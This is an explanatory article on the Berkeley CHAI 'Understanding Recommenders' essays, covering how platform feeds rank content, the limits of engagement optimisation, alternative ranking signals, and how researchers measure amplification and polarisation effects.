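# Understanding Recommenders: the Berkeley essays on how feeds rank content, what they do to users, and how to regulate them

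## The project, and how a feed is ranked

Understanding Recommenders is a series of essays about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see on services such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google News. It is a project of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, written by Jonathan Stray, Priyanjana Bengani and Luke Thorburn. Stray, a senior scientist at CHAI, works on the design of news recommenders and teaches on Columbia University's joint degree in computer science and journalism. Bengani is a senior research fellow at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Thorburn was a doctoral student at King's College London when the essays came out.

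Thorburn explained the project's purpose in a January 2023 interview with STAI CDT (2023), the doctoral training centre where he was studying. The three wanted to describe how recommenders affect society to people who work in policy and civil society and may have no technical background, without oversimplifying the technical detail. Each essay covers one theme, and they hoped the essays would serve as reference pieces "for some years to come". Regulators, platform employees and researchers had already sent favourable comments. Thorburn has since consulted on recommenders for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and advised Meta on AI alignment, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile of him.

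The essays with a known title and date are these:

- 20 January 2022, *How Platform Recommenders Work*: the stages by which a platform gets from everything it holds to what one user sees.
- 11 March 2022, on Medium, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?*: why watching people's choices cannot show what they want or what is best for them.
- 27 April 2022, *What’s Right and What’s Wrong with Optimizing for Engagement*: what engagement is, and why platforms go on ranking for it despite known harms.
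- 19 May 2022, in Tech Policy Press, *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*: three meanings of a word that the authors think too ambiguous for law.
- 8 August 2022, in Tech Policy Press, *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*: what platforms could disclose, under the headings of documentation, data, code and research.
- 17 April 2023, in Tech Policy Press, *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*: a proposal to drop three popular metaphors and study the cycle between what people engage with, see and think.
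- 28 April 2023, in Tech Policy Press, *Making Amplification Measurable*: five properties that a useful measure of amplification would need.
- 25 October 2023, in Tech Policy Press, *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*: the many meanings of diversity, and how platforms pursue some of them.

The dates for *How Platform Recommenders Work* and the engagement essay come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a US non-profit that cited both in a Supreme Court brief. The list is probably incomplete, because Thorburn told STAI CDT that the three had already written about measurement and influence by January 2023, but the essays above that are closest to those themes appeared three months later. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, still labelled the series "active" in April 2026.

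### From everything on the platform to a shortlist

In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray define a recommender as an algorithm that determines which items from a large set to show a user. The set might be every song on Spotify, every news article published today, or only the posts of a person's friends. Companies keep their algorithms secret, but every large platform that had disclosed enough information for them to tell used the same broad design, a pipeline in which each stage passes a smaller or better-ordered set of items to the next.

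The first stage is moderation, which Thorburn and colleagues define as the automated filters that take items out of the pool before any recommending starts. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which also includes writing policy, human rating and hearing appeals. Some filters exist because a country's laws make companies liable for hosting certain material, such as defamation, hate speech or copyright infringements. Others enforce a platform's own policies on things like nudity or health misinformation. Instead of removing an item, a filter can flag it, which lowers its position at a later stage. Moderation typically runs once, with the same result for all users, while every later stage depends on the user.

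The remaining pool may still hold millions of items, far too many to score carefully each time someone opens an app. Candidate generation cuts it to about 500 that might interest the user. In early 2022, this was fairly simple on the Twitter timeline and the Facebook News Feed, because users had already chosen which people and groups to hear from. The candidates were what those people and groups had posted since the user last logged in, plus unseen posts that had ranked high in earlier sessions.

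The YouTube homepage and Instagram's Explore view regularly show items from accounts that the user does not follow, so there is no ready-made shortlist. The platform creates one by running a version of its ranking model that needs less computation over the larger pool. If the full model is a large neural network that predicts whether the user will engage with an item, the shortlisting model may be a small network trained to imitate it. The small network will make more mistakes, and later stages cannot recover an item that it scores too low, because that item never reaches the full model. Bengani and colleagues make the same point about variety, which later reordering cannot add if the shortlisted items are all alike.

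### The value model

Ranking gives each candidate a number, which is supposed to capture the value of showing that item to that user in that context, and then sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. The value in question is some combination of value to the user, to whoever made the item, to the platform and to society. Thorburn and colleagues call the formula that produces the number a value model, a name that some platforms also use. On most platforms it consists mainly of predictions about engagement, meaning what users do with an item. Likes, comments and shares are engagement, and so are less deliberate signals such as a click on a link or the time a person spends looking at a post. In its simplest form the value model is a weighted sum:

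score = w₁ Pr(like) + w₂ Pr(comment) + w₃ Pr(share) + …

Here Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this post if the platform shows it, and w₁ is the weight the platform puts on likes.

The probabilities come from machine-learning models, which engineers train on records of past engagement solely to predict accurately what the user will do. The weights reflect a separate judgement about which actions are worth having. A feed full of quarrels can therefore result from accurate predictions and a heavy weight on comments, and better predictions would not fix it.

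Platforms set the weights in several ways. They may favour particular kinds of engagement, such as watch time on YouTube, or time in the app and return visits on TikTok. A weight can be negative if the action signals disapproval, such as tapping "See Fewer Posts Like This" on Instagram. Facebook's weights differ from user to user. Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to choose the weights that best serve an overriding metric, such as retention, that the formula does not directly include. Platforms also need to keep adjusting the weights. If designers make the like button bigger, more people press it, so each press is weaker evidence that the post was good, and the weight on likes should be reduced.

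Companies want revenue or loyal users, but they rank feeds by predicted engagement. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who wrote a long explainer for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, attributes this to the speed of the feedback. A company knows at once whether a user clicked on each post in the feed, but it can't measure how showing one post to one user affects next year's revenue. Engagement also seems to serve the company's goals. Tom Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that in experiments comparing the two, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay with a platform longer than people with unranked ones. Engagement is a much poorer guide to what those people would say they want.

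The choice of target affects what kind of content spreads. Until 2012, Narayanan writes, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails became widespread. The company then switched to expected watch time. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal. He suspects this is one reason clips of under 15 seconds still dominate there, although the company has long allowed longer ones.

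According to Thorburn and colleagues, no real platform ranks on engagement alone. The formula usually includes other terms that raise or lower an item's rank for reasons unrelated to what the user is likely to do. Many of these are integrity signals from the moderation stage, such as the probability that an article is low-quality news or that a page exists only to make money from ads.

An invented example shows what such a term can do. Suppose a platform uses this value model:

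score = Pr(like) + 5 Pr(comment) + 10 Pr(share) − 2 Pr(low quality)

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, one of two posts will go at the top of someone's feed. Post A is pleasant and unremarkable. Post B is the kind people argue about and share, and a classifier rates it as possibly problematic.

| Term | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
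| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Share | 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Engagement only | | | 0.17 | | 0.35 |
| Low quality | −2 | 0.005 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Final score | | | 0.16 | | 0.15 |

On engagement alone, B beats A by 0.35 to 0.17, even though the user is twice as likely to like A. Adding the integrity term puts A ahead by 0.16 to 0.15. B loses first place even though the classifier gives it a 90% chance of not being low quality. The order can also change when the posts and the user stay the same. Cutting the penalty from 2 to 1.8, or raising the weight on comments from 5 to 6, would put B back on top.

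Small penalties can greatly reduce the reach of a post that spreads by resharing. Narayanan simulated such a post moving through a network. Cutting the chance that a user would see it by 10% hardly changed its reach, but cutting that chance by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. He warns against reading anything into the exact figures, since the model is simple. Still, the result suggests why a platform might prefer quietly demoting a post to deleting it, and why a writer whose post does badly may not know whether the platform demoted it.

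### Re-ranking and the slate

The value model scores each item separately, so when a political story has angered many people, ten posts about it may all score well and fill the top ten places. Platforms therefore add a re-ranking stage, which moves items up or down to improve the mix across the whole list.

The rules Thorburn and colleagues found for keeping feeds varied are mostly mechanical. Instagram's Explore view lowers the scores of successive posts from the same author. YouTube has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear in any stretch of the list. Bengani and colleagues add an example meant to prevent harm rather than boredom. TikTok tries to avoid showing runs of videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, on the view that a cluster of them may be harmful even if a single one is not. All of these rules require a measure of how alike two items are, and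 there are many such measures. People also don't always want variety. Someone following live reports of an earthquake wants more of the same, as does a listener who has asked for jazz.

The top items in the re-ranked list form the slate, the set that the user sees in one session. A separate recommender picks any advertisements that go between them. The order matters even on a feed that shows only accounts the user follows, because people stop scrolling before they reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw about 30% of the posts in their feeds, which Narayanan cites to show how much a ranking algorithm can affect what users see without excluding anything.

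### How far to trust the account

Thorburn and colleagues based this description on company blog posts, academic papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaked documents. They had few other sources. Stray and colleagues surveyed what platforms disclosed in August 2022 and found hardly any source code. Reddit had opened its code in 2008 but eventually stopped updating the public copy. Twitter had released the code that ranked notes in Birdwatch, then a small fact-checking experiment.

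These sources are imperfect, because a company's blog post covers only what the company is willing to make public, and a leak shows one moment in a system that engineers keep adjusting. The reason to believe the account is that such different kinds of evidence support the same outline. But the essay doesn't give any platform's actual weights, so nobody could use it to work out where a given post would rank.

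Other explainers agree with it. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* describes large recommenders as following the same basic steps, with slight variations. Narayanan calls engagement prediction the core of the algorithm, though he allows that it may be a small fraction of the code. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (September 2025) still gave engagement, retention and revenue as the usual targets. This agreement is some support, but Narayanan, at least, relied on much the same mixture of company documentation, research papers and leaks, so his account is closer to a second reading of the same evidence than to an independent test.

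The 2022 description is out of date in one respect, which is that it has Facebook drawing candidates mostly from friends and groups. By 2023 Narayanan saw Facebook and Instagram moving towards TikTok's approach, where the platform picks posts from anyone and a creator's follower count matters much less. If he is right, when the platform makes its rough first cut from millions of items to a few hundred, it now makes choices that users used to make by deciding whom to follow.

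The essay appeared ten months before ChatGPT and does not mention large language models. They could be added to the pipeline without changing its structure. A value model needs a probability for each kind of engagement, and it computes the sum the same way whether that probability comes from an older neural network or from a language model that has read the post. Language models could also do the classifying behind the integrity terms. To find out how far a given platform has done this, one would need to check its own code and engineering papers, because agreement among outside explainers is not evidence either way.

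An outsider with the complete code would still need data on how people behave to know what a value model does in practice. Stray and colleagues point out that a high weight on some type of content does not mean that users will see much of it, because that also depends on how much of it other people produce.

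## Deciding what a feed should rank for

A platform that gives predicted engagement most of the weight in its value model relies on the revealed preference assumption that what people do shows what they want. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani rejected this assumption in their March 2022 essay. According to CHAI's summary, they argued that people's choices reveal neither what they want nor what is best for them.

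A click on an article doesn't show whether the person enjoyed reading it or regretted it, as Stray explained in a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. Meta has found cases where users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. Even if a platform knew what users wanted, giving it to them might still do harm. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder and that user wants dieting videos.

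### How more time can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how the assumption fails. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may decide that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, which would be fine if it held salad, but the guest is hoping that someone will take the chips away.

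In the model, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2 control what a user does. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. The user views items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. Each item gives system 2 an average value v until the user has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that further items will still have value for the user. For each item viewed, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

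A session therefore has a stretch that system 2 wants, followed by a stretch in which system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps scrolling. Adding the two gives:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Some invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1, show what follows:

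| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals more to system 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Appeals slightly more again | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can see how many items people view, but not how much they benefit. Engagement roughly doubles in both the second and third rows, so both feeds look like great improvements, but one doubles the benefit and the other removes nearly all of it. In the last row, a small further push makes the user quit "cold turkey", which the platform could not have predicted from its rising engagement figures. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the feed with the highest engagement leaves the user with no benefit at all. But content that appeals to system 1 may also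 be more valuable to system 2, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge.

The platform in this model has only one goal, its users' welfare, so removing advertising would not solve the problem. Neither would a browser plug-in designed to help users, if it re-ranked the feed using the same behavioural data. But the model doesn't show how much of a real feed is content that users consume on impulse and how much is content they value on reflection.

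### The platforms' case for engagement

According to CHAI, the project's April 2022 essay says that platforms will probably keep optimizing for engagement.

Platforms rank for engagement mainly to retain users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which Stray co-authored, collected the public evidence after a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. These comparisons don't quite isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feeds also used many other ranking terms and the chronological ones usually kept some quality filters.

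Stray told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Kleinberg's model supports this, since system 2 decides whether to open the app, but it implies only that the benefit is above zero. For example, the user in the third row of the table keeps coming back for a benefit of 1 when 10 was available.

Engagement data are also plentiful. Meta gets billions of examples of likes and other interactions, while any replacement for engagement has to score every candidate post for every user from much less data.

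### What users say about the tweets they get

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between what Twitter's engagement-based algorithm shows users and what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each person they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, saying what emotions each one expressed and provoked, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

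The researchers randomized only the order of the tweets. Everyone rated both sets, and nobody was assigned to use one feed or the other, so the study measures what the algorithm selects and how people immediately react to it. The table gives the results in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological tweets |
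|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The algorithm picked angrier and more divisive tweets than a chronological feed would, and people liked its political selections less. Overall, though, they slightly preferred the tweets it chose. So the study supports a narrower claim than the essay makes. It shows that engagement was a particularly bad guide to which political tweets people wanted to see on Twitter in 2023.

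Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This selection was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one avoided this imbalance and greatly reduced hostile content, but it means that designers decide the cases the user's answers leave open.

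The simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The study is also not a fully independent check on the essays. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) state in the preprint that CHAI funded the work, and they thank Stray and Thorburn for feedback.

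Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, did not find the same drawback. They asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to choose and order posts from a set of 15 for a fictional person's news feed. The resulting feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than an engagement ranking of the same posts, and were about as politically mixed. The study was small, and the researchers picked participants who had engaged with low-quality news they said they didn't want. The difference in task may also explain the result, because Milli's participants said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim's chose for somebody else, and people may prescribe more variety for others than they would choose for themselves.

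A larger study suggests that some kinds of engagement mislead more than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own, at −0.15, and the mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

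Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted people's values. The posts people replied to fitted much less well, presumably because people reply to argue. X's published code put up to 27 times as much weight on a predicted reply as on a predicted like, so if that explanation is right, X could reduce the mismatch by changing one weight, without any new data. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this experimentally, and they had usable engagement records for only 149 people. The change also faces a commercial obstacle, because the platform staff at Cunningham's workshop thought that high-effort engagement, such as a long comment, was especially valuable for retention.

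### What else a platform could rank for

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* discusses what feeds should rank for instead of engagement, a question that critics of engagement tend to leave open. Its 21 authors came from universities and non-profits as well as Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They argue that a list of harms is not enough, because a ranking algorithm needs a goal. For example, a rule against false news does not determine which true stories to put first.

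Stray and colleagues compiled a list of relevant values from earlier surveys and asked about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, to rate them for particular kinds of recommender. The list can't be turned directly into a formula, because the values conflict. Free expression can make other users feel unsafe. Inferring that someone has a disease could get them useful information early but invade their privacy. The researchers leave the procedure for settling such conflicts as an open problem.

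The later work by Cunningham and colleagues is more practical. It covers signals that platforms can already add to their value models, mainly quality scores, surveys and user controls.

A quality score rates an item, for example as clickbait or as informative, regardless of who sees it. The benefit of ranking by quality arrives late. Facebook removed some quality terms from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active than the others. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade a team to accept worse figures now for a gain in two years.

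Somebody also has to decide what counts as quality. A platform can avoid judging content directly by looking at who engages with it. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that material with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than material that appealed to one side. Sparkable, a small non-profit platform described by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, promotes posts rated highly by people who have disagreed on other topics.

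A platform can survey users with questions such as whether a post was worth their time. It asks a small random sample and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The value model then uses this prediction in the same way as the probability of a click. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political content cut views of misinformation by 12%.

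The predictions can be poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Wording also matters a lot. Asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry, so companies have some room to choose the question that produces the answer they want. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

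In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that surveys helped retention, though several platforms had told them that surveys did. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) has since provided some. Meta asked viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well each video matched their interests. Only 48.3% of the matches identified by its earlier rules for guessing people's interests were correct. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking increased total engagement by 5.2% and also improved retention.

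That is good evidence that a platform can use people's survey answers to rank content without losing users. But Meta asked about interest, which is close to what engagement already measures. Ranking by whether people thought their time was well spent might have lost the company more users.

User controls, such as a button for seeing less of something, let people correct the feed themselves. Stray estimated that 1% or 2% of users use them. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Some people also misuse controls, for instance by reporting posts to bury an opponent. Simple controls can still be useful, though. Facebook found in 2022 that learning from clicks on the small X on each post reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

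Controls may work better if people can explain what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred feeds built from interviews 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. A separate group who set up their feeds manually showed no clear preference for the result. However, most people don't use the buttons for controlling their feeds, and an interview takes more effort.

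### Diversity as a second target

Besides choosing what to score items for, a platform must also decide what kind of variety its re-ranking stage should aim for. In their October 2023 essay, Bengani and colleagues distinguish the variety each user gets from the variety of producers who find an audience, and describe measures for both.

For users, a common measure is intra-list diversity, the average difference between every pair of items in a slate. For producers, coverage is the percentage of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one person. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly attention is spread. It is 0 if every item gets the same number of plays and close to 1 if a single item gets nearly all of them.

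Some of these measures can improve while another gets worse, as in this made-up example. A service has two listeners and four podcasts, two about politics and two about football. At first it recommends the more popular podcast on each subject to both listeners. Each listener gets a mix of subjects, but coverage is 50% and, if they play everything recommended, the Gini coefficient is 0.5. The service then learns their tastes and recommends both politics podcasts to one listener and both football podcasts to the other. Coverage rises to 100% and the Gini coefficient falls to 0, but each listener now gets only one subject.

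*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a similar result from a field experiment at Spotify, which used a shelf called "Podcasts to try" near the top of the app's home screen. According to Bengani and colleagues, personalized recommendations cut the diversity of what individuals streamed by 11.5%, while the diversity of podcasts streamed across all users rose by almost 6%. Less popular podcasts got a larger share of the listening, which was good for small producers. Whether Spotify became more diverse therefore depends on whether one cares about small producers or the variety each listener hears. For news, Bengani and colleagues think the answer often depends on how one thinks democracy should work.

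## Measuring what a ranking algorithm does

A platform that gives its feed a new goal has to find out what the change did. It can measure the effect on what people see largely by counting posts. Measuring the effect on what people think takes a different kind of study, because a feed can change a great deal without changing anyone's mind.

### Amplification compared with a baseline

Critics often accuse recommenders of "amplifying" certain content, such as false news or one party's posts. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray and colleagues propose a precise version of the idea, which they call relative algorithmic amplification. It is the change in how widely a platform distributes content under one algorithm compared with another, holding user behaviour constant. They ask five things of any measure of it:

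1. It should define the content. The amount of "fake news" depends heavily on the definition, so researchers should publish the instructions they gave to human raters or the accuracy of their classifier.
2. It should name the baseline, the alternative algorithm that serves as the comparison.
3. It should count impressions, the number of times people saw the content. Likes and shares depend more on the users than on the algorithm.
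4. It should separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of user behaviour.
5. It should give a time horizon, because the effect after a week may differ from the effect after a year.

Suppose the average user of a service sees 30 posts about dieting a month. On a reverse-chronological feed, that user would have seen 20, so the amplification ratio against that baseline is 30/20, or 1.5. A random selection from everything on the service would have shown the user 40, because dieting posts are common there, and the ratio against that baseline is 30/40, or 0.75. The algorithm amplifies these posts by half or suppresses them by a quarter, depending on the baseline. Stray and colleagues think no baseline is neutral, because nobody can say how many people ought to see a given post, and they recommend comparing more than two algorithms.

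Since 2016, Twitter had kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed, which provided a baseline. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets from a given set. A tweet counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. They adjusted for the size of the groups, so an amplification of 0% means that both groups were equally likely to see the tweets. The ratio of 1.5 in the dieting example would be 50% on this scale.

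Huszár and colleagues applied the measure to tweets that legislators in seven countries posted between April and August 2020. In six countries, the ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, for instance, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. But when they calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no association with party.

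Both results can be true because the measure counts people rather than impressions. For example, two parties might have two politicians each, with every politician reaching 20 of every 100 users on the chronological feed and 40 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100%. If the first party's politicians reach the same 20 people on the chronological feed but two separate sets of 40 on the ranked feed, the party's audience grows from 20 to 80, an amplification of 300%. If the second party's politicians reach two separate sets of 20 on the chronological feed but the same 40 on the ranked feed, the party's audience stays at 40, an amplification of 0%. If everyone sees one tweet from each politician who reaches them, counting impressions gives 100% for both parties.

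Milli and colleagues also compared Twitter's two feeds, but they measured amplification by subtracting the number of tweets an account had in one feed from the number it had in the other. This makes accounts that tweet often look more amplified than a ratio would.

### Why user behaviour and time cause trouble

A platform can't isolate the effect of a ranking algorithm just by trying one algorithm and then another and comparing the impressions, because a new algorithm also changes user behaviour. Users learn how it works and may acquire new tastes from what they see, while creators start making more of whatever does well. Stray and colleagues suggest three partial remedies: randomized experiments, measurements at different points in time, and studies that fix in advance what participants will click on.

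In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used bots to hold viewing behaviour fixed. They took viewing histories from 125 real people, most of whom watched far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation.

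On YouTube in the early 2020s, bots that blindly followed the recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than real users chose, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. But the users had also seen YouTube's recommendations when they made their choices, so the experiment can't show what they would have watched without any.

Behaviour also takes time to settle. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm. After Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. Ideally, a study would measure the equilibrium effect, which is the difference that remains once everyone has adjusted. Stray and colleagues are unsure whether a constantly changing platform ever reaches an equilibrium, and think researchers may only be able to estimate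 short-run effects.

A permanent control group like Twitter's helps, but it isn't isolated from other users. Users on the chronological feed still saw what users on the ranked feed chose to share. Huszár and colleagues expect this made the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its algorithm, so the experiment had changed the algorithm it was measuring.

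Interference between groups can even reverse a result. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a new algorithm for promoting videos on Weixin Channels, a short-video platform. They applied it to half of the creators in an ordinary test, and the usual comparison showed a significant improvement in one outcome. They also divided part of the market into sections where viewers could see only their own section's creators, and ran the new algorithm throughout one section and the old one throughout another. The new algorithm made the same outcome significantly worse in this second test. In the ordinary test, videos under the new algorithm had crowded out the rest, taking 56% of the views instead of the expected 50%, and had reached different kinds of viewers. Platforms rarely split their services into sections because it is expensive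 and leaves each viewer with fewer videos to choose from.

### From filter bubbles to feedback loops

Even a perfect measure of impressions can't show whether a feed makes people more extreme or more hostile. This worry is popularly described as an "echo chamber", a term Cass Sunstein popularized in 2001, a "filter bubble", from Eli Pariser's 2011 book, or a "rabbit hole". In their April 2023 essay, Stray and colleagues argue that these terms are too muddled to guide research. A filter bubble can mean that everyone gets different information, that a network leaves out relevant voices, or that a person's recommendations become less varied over time. Some researchers measure it by how often people visit news sites from the other political side, and others by the average slant of the videos YouTube recommends, so their results can't be compared.

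The essay proposes studying a loop between what people engage with, what they see and what they think. People engage with some kinds of content more than others, which researchers call selective exposure, and the recommender then shows them more of what they engage with. If this changes what they think, they may become still more selective, and the loop repeats. The effect can't grow forever, because re-ranking rules keep some variety in the feed and people also hear from friends and family. The platform directly controls only the step from engagement to what people see. A study that finds a one-sided feed covers only part of the loop, since people may see one-sided content without believing it.

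In 2023, Stray and colleagues found some evidence for every step. Bots that watched partisan or weight-loss videos got more of them, as expected from a system that responds to engagement. But bots stick to one kind of video more than people do, so these studies can exaggerate how much extreme content real users get.

Most research on whether media change minds was about advertising and television. Political advertisements had small effects on voting preferences, and watching more Fox News had a modest effect on how people voted. Facebook ran the largest experiments on feeds. A message at the top of the feed increased voter turnout, and changing the emotional tone of people's feeds changed the emotions in their own posts.

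Selective exposure was weak on average. People seek out information they agree with more than they avoid information they disagree with, and strong partisans seem more likely than moderates to engage with the other side's content. These partisans may read it selectively or find it through a fellow partisan's dismissive post. It is difficult to show that beliefs cause engagement, because a researcher would have to change what people believe.

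Since these studies all measured different things, nobody could combine their results to test for a feedback loop. Stray and colleagues therefore outline three experiments that share one set of measures, using the example of a video platform that might be pushing people towards violent extremism. A classifier would rate how extreme each video is. In the first experiment, a browser extension engages with extreme videos in the background, and the researchers check whether the user's recommendations become more extreme. In the second, they add videos to people's feeds and survey their sympathy for violence before and after. In the third, they observe whether the same people engage with different videos now that their views have changed. All three might run for about six months.

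Adding extreme videos could radicalize someone, so the essay suggests that the second experiment should perhaps only make feeds milder. The first seems to need a similar limit, because it would make a real person's recommendations more extreme unless the extension hid them. In the third, the participants' feeds would have changed along with their views, so either could explain a change in what they engaged with.

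### Experiments on real feeds

Later field experiments have mostly tested whether what people see changes what they think. The 2020 trial of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, which cut the time people spent on both, also measured political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that people saw more political and untrustworthy content on the chronological feeds, but that their political knowledge and polarization had not changed significantly after three months.

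In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), part of the same collaboration with Meta, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the algorithm but demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned people on X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank people's X feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Stray, Baker and colleagues then extended the technique to three platforms at once in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

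Several of these studies measured affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party and its supporters. A common way to measure it is a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Sample | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months, 2020 | Like-minded sources down from 54% of views to 36% | None detected on eight main measures |
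| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks, 2023 | Algorithm on or off | On: opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: none detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 10 days, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X | 6 months, 2024–25 | Five rankings meant to benefit society | Gap between feelings towards own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

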